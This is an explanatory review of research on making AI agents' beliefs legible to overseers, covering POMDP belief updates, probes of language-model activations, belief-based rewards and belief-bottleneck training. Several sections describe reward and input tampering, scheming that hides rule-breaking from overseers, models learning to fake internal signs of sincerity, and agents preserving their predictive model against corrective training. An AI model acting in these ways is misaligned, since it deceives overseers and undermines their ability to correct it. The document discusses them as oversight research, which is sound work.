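# Transparent beliefs in AI agents: whether training can make them legible, and how an overseer might read them

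## What an agent's belief state is and what would make it transparent

An AI agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot that moves crates around a warehouse or a language model that repairs software by running commands and reading their output. Agents like these rarely observe everything relevant to their choices. The robot's camera does not reach behind the shelves, and the language model has not opened every file. The agents act on an estimate of the rest, which researchers call the agent's belief state. "Belief" here means whatever in the agent functions as an estimate, and does not imply consciousness.

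A belief is transparent, or legible, if someone outside the agent can read it correctly and the agent acts on it. Transparent beliefs are of interest because capable agents are hard to supervise. An overseer (the person, institution or program that checks an agent and can reward, correct or stop it) usually has only the agent's outputs and some sensor data, and an agent may be able to make both look better than the facts warrant. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) discusses basing agents' rewards on their beliefs instead, and leaves to future experiments the question of "whether transparent beliefs can be incentivized".

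### Acting without seeing everything

The standard mathematical model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research to problems in AI. The paper's opening example is a robot in an office building. The robot has a map, but it sometimes overshoots when it turns, and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner to its sensors.

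A POMDP has a state, the full situation at a given moment, which the agent cannot see. At each step the agent takes an action, and the state changes with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The agent then receives an observation, whose probability depends on the action and the new state. A numerical reward measures how well the step went. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards usually count for less.

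An agent in this position needs some kind of memory. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) gives a small example with two states that look identical to the agent. In each state, one action moves the agent to the other state and earns a reward, while the other leaves it in place and brings an equal penalty. The action that earns the reward is different in each state. An agent that always picks the same action is rewarded at most once and penalized on every step after that, and an agent that flips a coin breaks even on average. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two, which earns a reward on every step after at most one mistake.

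### The belief state and how evidence changes it

The simplest memory is the complete history, but that grows without limit. The belief state replaces it with one probability for each possible state, given everything the agent has done and observed. Statisticians call such a distribution a posterior. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, Bayes' rule turns the old belief *b* into a new belief *b′*:

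b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing *o* on arrival. The sum adds up the probability of reaching *s′* from each state the agent might have been in. Multiplying by O gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

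Take a robot that has to find out whether a door is locked. The door does not change, so the sum reduces to the old probability. The robot's sensor is right 90% of the time, and the robot starts at 0.5. After one reading of "locked", the probability that the door is locked is

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

and after a second reading that agrees it is

0.9 × 0.9 / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.988.

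If the second reading is "unlocked" instead, the robot's belief returns to 0.5. These updates rely on the robot's model of its sensor, which assumes that errors are independent. If a smudge on the lens spoils both readings in the same way, the second adds no information and the belief should stay at 0.9.

A robot that has read "locked" and then "unlocked" holds the same belief as a robot that has read nothing, so the two have no reason to choose differently. More generally, Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a properly computed belief state is a "sufficient statistic" for the past, meaning that once the agent has it, no further detail of the history would tell the agent more about the current state or raise its expected reward. Anyone who could read the belief state would therefore have all the information from the agent's past that matters for making a good choice.

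The most likely state alone does not determine what an agent should do. Suppose a robot gains 1 point for calling a locksmith if a door is locked and loses 20 points if it is not. If the robot gives "locked" a probability of 0.9, the call has an expected value of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and at 0.988 the expected value is about +0.74. "Locked" is the most likely state in both cases, but only the second belief justifies the call. At 0.9, the robot should take a moment for another reading. An overseer who learns only that the robot "thinks the door is locked" could not predict whether it will call the locksmith or take another reading.

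Actions shift beliefs as well. In another example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot stands somewhere in a row of four cells. It can recognise only the third, which is the goal, and its moves go the wrong way one time in ten. It begins by giving equal probability to the other three cells. After trying to move east twice without seeing the goal, it gives a probability of 0.736 to the cell at the far east end, because not seeing the goal is also evidence of where it is.

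### Where a belief can sit

In these examples the belief is a table of probabilities, which anyone can read. Such tables are practical only for small problems whose transition and observation probabilities are known. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts make more than a billion possible states.

Most current agents are neural networks that learn from data. Many learn by reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores the agent's behavior and an algorithm adjusts the network to raise the score. Nobody builds a belief state into these networks, but a recurrent network carries a list of numbers from each step to the next and revises it with every observation, which is the same pattern as the Bayes update. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained such networks on navigation tasks for which they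 could compute or closely approximate the correct belief. As training went on, the internal numbers carried more information about the part of the belief that mattered for reward and less about irrelevant variables.

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained recurrent networks only to predict reward, on two tasks from earlier mouse experiments. A linear formula applied to the trained networks' internal states accounted for 61% and 67% of the variation in the correct beliefs. Before training, the figures were already 38% and 41%, so a partly successful readout is weak evidence that a network has learned anything. Small networks also predicted reward well, but their internal states looked less like beliefs.

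Ordinary reward, then, puts some pressure on a network to form beliefs, but only those that help it get reward. An overseer who wants to know about something else, such as a side effect that no one penalises, may find little information about it in the network.

Language models are the case that matters most at present. A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. As it processes the text, its successive layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate program, to read one property from those activations. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on symbols from processes whose hidden states they had designed. One process had three hidden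 states, and a linear probe recovered the correct probabilities of those states given the symbols so far, in fine detail. In another process, some distinct beliefs led to the same prediction for the next symbol, but the activations for those beliefs still differed.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found something similar in Llama 3.2, a model trained on general text. They gave it series of numbers drawn from a bell curve, and its activations came to encode the bell curve's mean and spread along curved surfaces. A probe that worked on one part of a surface did poorly farther along it. In all of these experiments the researchers knew the correct posterior beforehand, which nobody does for a question like whether a software change will break a company's billing system.

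Numbers inside a network are also hard to interpret because they are unlabeled. Everitt and colleagues point out that one predictive model may encode 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reader who assumed the wrong encoding would get the belief backwards, and further training can change the encoding.

An agent can also write down its beliefs. In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an agent in which one language model keeps a list of short claims about the environment, each labelled on a scale from "confirmed" to "unknown", and a second model chooses actions given that list. They note that the free-form summaries many agents write tend to reduce the whole distribution to a single best guess, losing the uncertainty. An overseer can read written beliefs without decoding them, but they may not be what drives the agent's behaviour.

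### Encoded, used and stated

When asking what an agent believes, it helps to distinguish encoded, used and stated information. Encoded information is what an outsider could in principle recover from the agent's internals. Used information is what affects the agent's choice, and stated information is what the agent reports. For the robot at the door, a probe might recover a probability of 0.988 for "locked" while the robot says the door is probably open and walks round to another entrance. Its report is then false, but its choice is consistent with the encoded information. Or the robot might correctly report "locked" and push at the door anyway.

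The second of these cases has occurred in practice. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,194 decisions by the language model gpt-oss-20b in a small maze with a key and a locked door. The model received the complete map at every step, so missing information could not explain its mistakes. The paper describes three examples in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved in that direction. Three examples are only illustrative, but a broader count is consistent with them. As the model reasoned, the researchers tracked its preferred action and its answers to six questions about the current state. The preferred action changed 682 times, and at least one answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those instances.

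Okcu and colleagues also tested whether information they could decode influenced the model's choice. They picked a set of activations that predicted how settled the decision was and pushed them in a direction associated with a different action. The model switched to that action 3.6% of the time, no more often than after a random push. Adding one sentence to the model's reasoning, stating that its second choice was correct, reversed the preference in most cases, even when the model had been more than 95% settled. The researchers acknowledge that other edits to the activations might have worked better, but a successful probe establishes only that information is encoded, not that the model uses it to choose.

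This is why Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, list use, accuracy, coherence and uniformity as requirements for calling an internal representation a belief. Economists usually get honest probabilities from people by paying them according to how good their forecasts turn out to be. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that this does not work on language models, because a model cannot receive the money and may not care about it.

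We can still compare what a model states with what it does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave models descriptions of patients, asked for the probability of a disease, and asked separately for a diagnosis. If the stated probability contains everything the model has gathered about the patient, adding the diagnosis should not improve a prediction of the true condition based on that probability. It did improve the prediction in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. The improvement was modest for the stronger models. Adding the diagnosis cut prediction error by about 5 or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, compared with 15% for Llama 4.

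More capable models seem to respond more consistently to different questions about the same case. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave each model 16 differently worded questions and decisions about the same case, and tried to predict some of the responses from a single number inferred from the others. The cases came from kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and social science experiments. This worked well for the best models, and a single probability they stated directly predicted responses over 90% as well as the number inferred from all the other responses. Weak models were far less coherent.

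That is encouraging, but the models had nothing obvious to gain from a false report in these tasks, and Yamin and colleagues say outright that their tests would not catch a sufficiently sophisticated agent that misreports on purpose. Copies of the same model may also hold different beliefs. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, roughly half of the variation in the stated probabilities for that case depended on which reasoning preceded the answer. An overseer who asks a fresh copy of the model may therefore get an honest answer that differs from the belief of the copy doing the work.

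A belief is transparent if its encoded, used and stated versions agree and an outsider can check that they do without taking the agent's word for it. A transparent belief can still be false. A robot with a smudged lens can be transparent and wrong about the door, and its overseer is then well placed to notice the error and clean the lens. It is still unsettled whether training can favour this agreement and whether an outsider can verify it.

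## Rewarding an agent on what it believes instead of what it observes

Reinforcement learning usually computes an agent's reward from observations, such as a camera image or the output of a software test. An agent that can change the observations without changing the facts behind them can collect the reward without doing the task. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposed computing the reward from the agent's model of the world instead. Everitt and colleagues call this a belief-based reward and work out when it removes the agent's reason to manipulate its observations. One condition is that the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, so those beliefs must be at least partly transparent.

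### Fake diamonds on the camera

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a gridworld, a board of square tiles on which an agent moves one tile at a time. The agent can push rocks and diamonds, and its intended task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. Its camera covers only the four tiles to its upper right, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the camera's latest view of the goal area. Each visit to one special tile adds a fake diamond to the camera's picture, and each visit to another adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, like pictures taped to the lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, all of them disappear and the camera works normally again.

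The agent earns the most reward by visiting the fake-diamond tile until diamonds fill its view and then walking to the goal area, so it never has to move a real diamond. This is input tampering, which means the agent changes how its observations relate to the facts that matter for the task in a way its designers didn't intend. Turning the camera also changes what the agent sees, but designers expect that. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving.

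An agent has an incentive to tamper if it can do so and tampering raises its reward. Everitt and colleagues check for this with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the gridworld, arrows lead from the agent's actions to the state of the camera, then to the observation, and then to the reward. A chain like this means that tampering may raise the reward, but doesn't prove that it does. If there is no such chain, the agent has no incentive to tamper, however capable it is.

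Even with ordinary rewards, an agent has some reason not to cover its camera lens if the reward function uses the same camera, because the agent would then have trouble finding its way. That reason disappears if the reward comes from a separate camera above the goal area, since the agent can fool that camera and keep its own view clear.

### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard was responding to a more general version of the problem. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had described a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. They argued that several kinds of agent would choose to use the box, including those that seek reward and those that only try to predict their next observation.

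People mostly avoid this kind of self-delusion, and Hibbard considered his own case to find out why. He couldn't see his dogs, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged that they were reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs as his mental model represented them, which gave him a reason to keep the model accurate. Watching a film on television would change what he saw but not what he believed about the dogs.

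His formal version has two steps. The agent first finds the most probable model *q* of its environment, given its history *h* of actions and observations. It then computes its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise, from what the model implies about the hidden facts:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × v(h, z)

Here *z* is one possible course of hidden events, P(z | h, q) is the probability the agent assigns to it, and v(h, z) is how good the outcome would be if *z* had happened. The sum runs over every possible *z*. Observations affect the utility by changing the agent's beliefs.

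In one of Hibbard's two small examples, the environment contains a value that is either true or false. The environment picks this value at random every fourth step and otherwise keeps it the same. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value. If it watches the environment, it is right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it uses the delusion box, it loses track of the real value and averages 0.5, so it doesn't use the box. If the score depended on matching the *observed* value instead, the agent could use the box to make every observation agree with its guess and score 1 each time.

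Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a general proof. The argument also relies on the agent needing new information. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model can forecast everything without observing it, so its utility gives it no further reason to keep its observations accurate.

An agent might instead rewrite its utility function to make it easier to satisfy. Hibbard proves that an agent will not do this if it judges the rewrite by its current utility function, changes only for a strict improvement, and runs a program that nothing in the environment can read or alter. The last condition is hard to meet for software on an ordinary computer.

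The utility function is the hardest part of the proposal to write, because designers have to write it before the agent has learned its model and cannot know how the model will represent the things they care about. Hibbard's solution is to describe those things first and match the descriptions to structures in the model later. For a utility of "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", the agent's model must contain something that corresponds to John Smith and something that corresponds to his health. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning until something does. Hibbard assumes that matching algorithms exist but does not supply one. His *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that errors in the model become errors in the utility function and recommends recomputing both as the agent gains experience.

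Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this matching may be very hard if the agent is a neural network whose internal states its designers cannot interpret, so they tried an approach that requires less. For each outcome, their agent forecasts both the reward its sensor will report and the reward an honest evaluator would report, given the agent's uncertainty about what the evaluator wants. Suppose a chess-playing agent considers rewiring its sensor to report a win every time. It is then certain that the sensor will report a win, but much less certain that an honest evaluator would. The agent may take only actions for which the two forecasts agree, and Everitt and Hutter prove that this restriction removes the incentive to tamper in a one-step setting.

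Designers of such an agent do not have to find where its network represents "I have rewired my sensor", but they must be able to ask the agent for its probabilities and rely on the answers. Everitt and Hutter also leave open how to set up the forecasts so that they agree whenever the sensor is working properly.

### Why not use the whole history?

A reward function could also avoid rewarding faked observations by using the agent's complete history. In the gridworld, the latest picture does not show whether a diamond is fake, but the record of the agent's moves shows whether it visited the tile that adds fakes. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed policy reliably does the task, a history-based reward function can avoid input tampering by rewarding the agent only as long as it has followed that policy. In the gridworld, this function would reward an agent that takes one step up, walks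 to the right and then stops.

This solution is of little practical use, because a designer who already knew the right policy could program it directly. A useful reward function has to identify success however the agent achieves it. It therefore has to use a long record of actions and possibly corrupted observations to determine where the diamonds really are.

The agent computes its belief state from its history, so the belief state cannot contain more information than the history. Any belief-based reward can therefore be rewritten as a history-based one, by computing the belief from the history and then applying the reward function to the belief. Some history-based rewards cannot be rewritten as belief-based ones. For example, a history-based reward could differ between a robot that read "locked" and then "unlocked" and a robot that read nothing, but a belief-based reward could not, because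 the two robots have the same beliefs. Belief-based rewards are convenient because the belief state is short and contains everything the agent uses to plan. Everitt and colleagues leave it to experiments to find out which kind is easier to design or train, and suggest that the best reward functions may use both.

### When the encoding of beliefs changes

The agent in their analysis has a predictive model, which turns its history into a belief state and forecasts how that state will change. For each available policy, the agent forecasts its future belief states, applies its current reward function to them and adds up the results. It then picks the policy with the highest total. A good predictive model forecasts that after visiting the fake-diamond tile, the agent will believe that a fake diamond is on its lens and that the real one has not moved. That belief earns no extra reward, so the agent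 has no reason to visit the tile.

The predictive model can change, however, if the agent tampers with it or developers train it further. Suppose the model writes 90% confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and the reward is ten times the first number, so this belief earns 9 points. If a change reverses the encoding, the model writes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), which earns 1 point. Being 90% confident that the diamond is elsewhere now earns 9. The agent therefore does best by keeping diamonds out of the goal area, although neither the world nor the reward function has changed.

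An agent that takes such changes into account can foresee that it will work against its current objective after the switch. Everitt and colleagues conclude that it may therefore want to preserve its predictive model (their Claim 8). Updating the reward function whenever the model changes would also protect the agent's objective. If the agent guards its predictive model, its beliefs stay in an encoding familiar to the overseer, but it may resist training meant to correct its mistakes.

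An agent that ignores changes to its predictive model plans as if its present model will guide all its later choices. Changing the model makes no difference to the totals the agent computes, so it has no reason to influence the model in either direction (Claim 9). Whether an agent ignores these changes may depend on the learning algorithm. For the similar case of changes to the reward function, Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, may naturally ignore the changes, while some versions of a related algorithm called SARSA take them into account.

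Both claims assume that the reward function stays fixed. An agent that could rewrite it could get high reward whatever it believed. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem with a similar solution, in which the agent judges all its plans by its current reward function.

The claims also assume that the predictive model is private, meaning that the model and its beliefs affect the world only through the agent's actions. This is hard to reconcile with oversight. Suppose an overseer reads the agent's beliefs and halts it whenever the agent believes a machine is about to fail. The belief now affects the world directly, and an agent that loses reward when halted may have a reason to alter its model so that the belief never forms. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar case in which others can see an agent's reward function, and the agent changes it to convince them that it will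 cooperate. Claim 9 can hold when the reward function depends on the agent's beliefs, but it does not cover an overseer who reads those beliefs and intervenes.

### What the reward function still needs

Even an agent that does not tamper with its predictive model may not do the intended task. If the reward function misinterprets some belief states, the agent can earn reward by getting into those states. Everitt and colleagues observe that without tampering, the relationship between facts and beliefs stays stable, which makes the beliefs interpretable in principle, but they do not offer a method for interpreting them. A reward function built on a probe like those of Sarfati and colleagues could misinterpret beliefs outside the region where the probe works.

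The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether the task is going well, because training a model to predict observations only encourages it to track things that may affect later ones. In the gridworld, the fakes covering the camera lens can come off, and the camera then shows where the real diamonds are. To predict that picture, the model has to track the real diamonds even while the lens is covered. If the fakes were permanent, no later picture would depend on the real diamonds, and the model could stop tracking them without predicting any worse.

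Everitt and colleagues add that a reward function can encourage the agent to produce evidence by giving reward only when it is clear that the task is done. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to the diamond being in the goal area and can take one last, conclusive look. If its reward equals the probability it assigns, the agent gets 0.7 without looking. If it looks, it gets 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, which also averages 0.7. If the reward is instead 1 for a probability above 0.95 and 0 for anything lower, the agent gets nothing without looking and still averages 0.7 if it looks.

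An agent with correct beliefs can gain only a limited amount by choosing flattering evidence, because its average belief after looking must equal its belief before. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a fridge, where deciding to look inside should not change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. The agent with the 0.95 threshold could collect weak evidence and stop as soon as its belief passed the threshold, but it would succeed at most 0.7 / 0.95 ≈ 74% of the time. This limit does not hold if the agent's beliefs are incorrect, and training can make them so.

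### What an agent chooses and what training changes

Claims 8 and 9 concern an agent that compares plans and picks the best one. But a training algorithm also adjusts a network's parameters directly, and it keeps changes that raise the score even though the agent didn't choose them. Everitt and colleagues also restrict their analysis to outer alignment, which is whether the training process rewards the right thing. They leave out inner alignment, which is whether the trained network ends up pursuing what the process rewards.

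Suppose a single network controls the agent and also outputs *p*, its probability that the diamond is in the goal area. If the reward is *p*, the training algorithm can adjust any parameter that affects *p*. It could raise *p* by teaching the network to push diamonds, but it is much easier to shift one parameter so that *p* is close to 1 whatever the camera shows. *p* is then no longer a belief about the diamond, even though the network has not planned to deceive anyone and Claim 9 is not violated. Other parts of the network may still track the diamond correctly, in a form that the reward function does not read.

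A developer can block this route by training the predictive model only on its prediction errors, not on the reward. A false *p* then increases those errors whenever a later picture contradicts it. The reward still influences the predictive model indirectly, because it shapes the agent's actions, which determine the data the model learns from. Most language models have no separate predictive model, because the same parameters produce both their estimates and their actions.

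### Rewards that depend on thoughts

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that developers should study rewards of this kind because the usual ones are dangerous. In *“Behaviorist” RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming* (2025), he calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. Game scores and the reward models that score a chatbot's text are behaviorist. A reward for what the agent believes is non-behaviorist.

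Byrnes's main argument is that a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught lying. No overseer catches every lie, so training rewards honesty inconsistently, but it consistently rewards a policy of breaking the rules only when the agent can get away with it. He expects a capable agent to learn that policy, which would lead to scheming: acting cooperatively while looking for a chance to do something harmful.

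Byrnes considers whether developers could stage fake opportunities to misbehave and penalise any agent that takes them. He compares that agent to a prisoner caught and punished for several escape attempts, who learns which attempts fail but will still leave if the guards are gone and the door is open. He also considers whether an agent might learn "never break the rules" because it is simpler than a rule with an exception. He replies that today's algorithms could already learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue.

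Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that this supports "this might happen" but not the conclusion that such rewards are doomed. He argued that training rewards an agent for what it did over a limited period, so secret power-seeking is reinforced only if it increases the agent's reward within that period. He added that the AI systems that help with oversight only have to be good enough that the agent cannot systematically exploit them. Byrnes answered that he was describing what the agent would *want* to do if it were sure of getting away with it, not predicting that it would ever be sure.

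Shah's objections weaken the forecast, but they do not give an overseer a way to tell from behavior alone whether an agent is honest or is behaving well until it can pursue hidden goals. *Should We Be Behaviourist About AIs Values* (2025) argues that a deceptive AI must evaluate outcomes by its hidden goals somewhere, so researchers should look for that evaluation inside the system.

Byrnes takes compassion as evidence that rewards can depend on thoughts. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he imagines an all-powerful being who offers to buy his spouse a small bubble tea if he agrees to the destruction of a distant planet full of happy aliens, and nobody would ever know. He says he would refuse because merely believing the aliens had suffered would feel bad. An agent with a behaviourist reward would lose nothing by accepting.

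He also suggests how a brain might keep such a reward from wearing off. He proposes that the brain has a learned detector for other people that updates only when the senses pick up a real person. The detector still responds to thoughts of an absent friend, but it does not learn from them. Developers could copy this by training a belief reader only on cases where they know the facts and freezing it everywhere else. That would stop the reader from drifting, but it would not help if the encoding it reads changed.

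The best-known objection to such rewards is that they teach an AI to hide its thoughts. Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's version: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". Byrnes agrees that using such rewards in the straightforward way is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models. He argues that the brain avoids the most obvious form of the problem by storing beliefs and desires separately. Prediction errors update the beliefs and rewards update the desires, so a reward that depends on a belief does not directly distort it.

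A week later Byrnes added a footnote conceding that this is too simple. Suppose an agent already has two deceptive plans available, and a deception probe detects only one of them. The reward will not create the undetected plan, but if the agent happens to try it, training will make it more common. He still considers the separated design much less obviously doomed than the language-model version. One commenter proposed giving language models a similar separation by applying reward updates only to the parameters responsible for desires, but noted that such parameters may not exist. Researchers also disagree about whether to pursue this work, and *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends it against the worry that it would break the tools used to audit models.

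Another commenter used Byrnes's main argument against his proposal. If an agent can learn to lie when no one will catch it, the commenter argued, it can also learn to fake whatever internal sign of sincerity the reward function measures. Byrnes partly agreed, giving the example of curiosity rewards, which also depend on an agent's internal state and which he thinks make alignment harder.

Friedman and Duede (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, arguing that current methods for matching a language model's internal representations to beliefs and desires are too fragile to deliver the results researchers need. Belief-based rewards could still work, but their designers should also test them against the agent's behaviour. For example, if a reward function reads "the diamond is in the goal area" from a network, they should check whether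 the agent stops pushing the diamond.

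## Making an agent write down its beliefs and act from them

An overseer can ask a language model to write down its beliefs, but a model that still has its full history can write one thing and act on another. A belief bottleneck makes that harder. At each step, the agent writes a belief, software removes the history, and the agent has to choose its next action based on what it wrote.

This gives the agent a reason to write a good belief even if nobody grades it. For example, the robot at the door should call a locksmith if it is 98.8% confident that the door is locked, but not if it is 90% confident. If it writes "the door is probably locked" in both cases, it can't choose differently between them, so it will either call too early or miss a call worth making. Training for a higher score therefore favors beliefs that keep this detail.

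### Two calls per step

Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, built a bottleneck of this kind for language models. Their framework calls the same model twice at each step:

- new belief = model(instructions, old belief, last action, last observation)
- next action = model(instructions, new belief)

The first call uses the same information as the Bayes update in a POMDP, but the belief is ordinary text, so nobody has to list the possible states or their probabilities in advance.

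One of their examples comes from Wordle, a game in which the player has six tries to guess a five-letter word. The secret word was GUARD. The model had already written that the word contained an R, but not in second place, and did not contain C, O, N or Y. It then guessed STARE and learned that A and R were in the right places and the other three letters were wrong. In its new belief, it listed seven excluded letters and put A third and R fourth. The next call to the model included this belief but none of the earlier guesses. Both GUARD and WHARF fit the belief, and the model did not write down how likely it thought either was.

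Lidayan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 on 40 tasks in each of six environments. These were Wordle, the code-breaking game Mastermind, two games of guessing an object or a city by asking questions, a murder mystery, and a customer-service job that involves diagnosing a fault. In most environments, Gemini did as well with the bottleneck as with its full history. It did much better with the bottleneck in the murder mystery, because with the full history it tended to keep collecting clues until it ran out of steps. The DeepSeek models usually lost more performance than Gemini, particularly in the murder mystery and customer service, where observations are long passages of prose and what to keep is less obvious.

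The researchers also asked for a belief while leaving the history in place. This rarely improved performance over the history alone and sometimes made it much worse. DeepSeek R1 sometimes ignored the belief it had just written and worked out a new one from the history. An overseer would then have been reading a belief the agent did not use, which the bottleneck is meant to prevent.

### How errors spread

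An agent without its history can't check its beliefs against what happened earlier. In one game of Mastermind the secret code was 4518, and DeepSeek R1's belief correctly included it among the possible codes. R1 then guessed 4517 and learned that three digits were in the right place and the fourth was not in the code. Of the codes on its list, 4518, 4527 and 4537 fit that answer. But while updating its belief, R1 falsely recalled feedback on an earlier guess it had never made, concluded that the 7 must be correct, and wrote down only 4527 and 4537. It then had no record that could show where the mistake came from, although later feedback might still contradict its belief.

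The agent can also get stuck. When a customer answered "I'm not sure", the agent sometimes left its belief unchanged. Since its next action depended only on that belief, it asked the same question again. An agent with access to its history could see that it had already asked.

Lidayan and colleagues read the models' written beliefs and concluded that people could understand those of all three models. Two of their examples show that a belief can be easy to understand and still be wrong. After 15 questions in a game where the answer was a waistcoat, R1 had written that it was looking for a strapless, sleeveless piece of bridal wear, and Gemini that it was looking for a short-sleeved shirt worn with a tuxedo.

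### Training the model to write better beliefs

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their first task was Combination Lock, a version of Wordle with three different characters. The rules are simple enough that a program can compute exactly which characters are still possible in each position. A second language model translated the agent's written belief into a list of possibilities, and the belief earned 1 point if this list matched the program's exactly and 0 otherwise.

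These points were not part of the reward for playing the game, because an agent could have collected more by prolonging the game. Instead, the model wrote a second belief from the same information, and training favored whichever got the better grade. Grading stopped at the first wrong belief in each game, so that the model was not penalized repeatedly for one mistake.

Before training, the agent with the bottleneck did far worse than agents with the full history. Rewarding only wins closed most of the gap in success rate, though the agent still needed more guesses. With belief grading, it did about 20% better than the full-history agent. Early in training, after trying 0, 1 and 2 and learning that neither 1 nor 2 was in the lock, the model wrote that the first character could be 1 or 2. Near the end, it handled harder deductions correctly, and the second model could interpret its beliefs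 more easily.

Most tasks have no exact answer to grade beliefs against. Lidayan and colleagues tried another way of grading in a programming task where the agent asks a user up to ten questions before submitting code. They graded each new belief by how well the agent's own model could predict the user's latest reply from the old belief, the question and the new belief. A belief that captures what the user said makes the reply easy to predict. After 50 training steps, code from the graded agent passed 45.6% of tests, compared with 38.4% for the ungraded agent and 44.6% for an agent with the full history. After 100 steps, the two bottleneck agents, graded and ungraded, were about level at 46%, while the full-history agent had reached 52.6%. Grading therefore sped up learning but did not improve the final result. The bottleneck agents used about half as much memory as the full-history agent.

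### Keeping the reasoning as well

An agent's written beliefs can be part of its reasoning. In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write one block of text per turn as both its reasoning and its memory. Software deletes the older blocks, and the model is rewarded only for getting the task right. It learned to keep separate notes on each question. On tasks with 16 questions, it got an average of 1.97 right, compared with 0.57 for a model twice its size that lacked this training and kept all its earlier text. It also needed about a quarter of the memory.

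When Lidayan and colleagues trained MEM1 and ABBEL from the same starting model, MEM1 was slightly ahead on two questions, but on 16 questions ABBEL got 3.57 right to MEM1's 2.50. The full-history agent got 3.06 while using over nine times as much memory as ABBEL. Lidayan and colleagues argue that beliefs kept separate from reasoning are shorter and easier to interpret, and that developers can put pressure on them without affecting the reasoning in the same way.

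An overseer can still learn more from the longer text. In one example, the MEM1 agent had to work out which of two films had the older director. It wrote that one film came out in 1935 and the other in 1934, and "therefore" the first film's director was older. A reader can see that release dates don't show which director is older. If the agent had recorded only its conclusion, the reader would have had no reason to doubt it.

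Lidayan and colleagues used the separation to add a small penalty for long beliefs. The penalty depends on the longest belief in each attempt and shrinks as beliefs get shorter, because heavier pressure had made beliefs too short to be useful. With 16 questions, the penalty cut peak memory use by about a quarter and lowered the score from 3.57 to 3.43.

The beliefs changed in content as well as length. In the published example without a penalty, the agent listed the questions it still had to answer. The agent trained with a penalty no longer did this and wrote only its conclusions, one of which compared 888 7th Avenue with a building at 110 West 7th Street, although the question was about 200 West Street. Leaving out the open questions makes the beliefs less useful to an overseer, who may care more about what the agent doesn't know than about its conclusions. The researchers also warn that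 an agent can shorten its beliefs by searching less and relying on what it remembers from training.

### Agent-BRACE and its belief reward

A belief that lists only conclusions also leaves out how sure the agent is. Agent-BRACE, the system of Singh and colleagues, keeps a list of claims and labels each one "confirmed", "almost certain", "probable", "possible", "unlikely", "doubtful" or "unknown". Its belief model updates the list using the goal, the previous list and the new observation. Its policy model then uses the goal, the updated list and the same observation to choose an action.

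In one text-based cooking game, the agent stood in a pantry with a closed door to the south. The belief model labelled the southern exit "possible" and the location of the cookbook "unknown". After the agent opened the door, the belief model changed the exit's label to "confirmed" and left the cookbook's location "unknown". The instructions forbid the belief model to write plans or intentions, so its list of beliefs describes only the situation.

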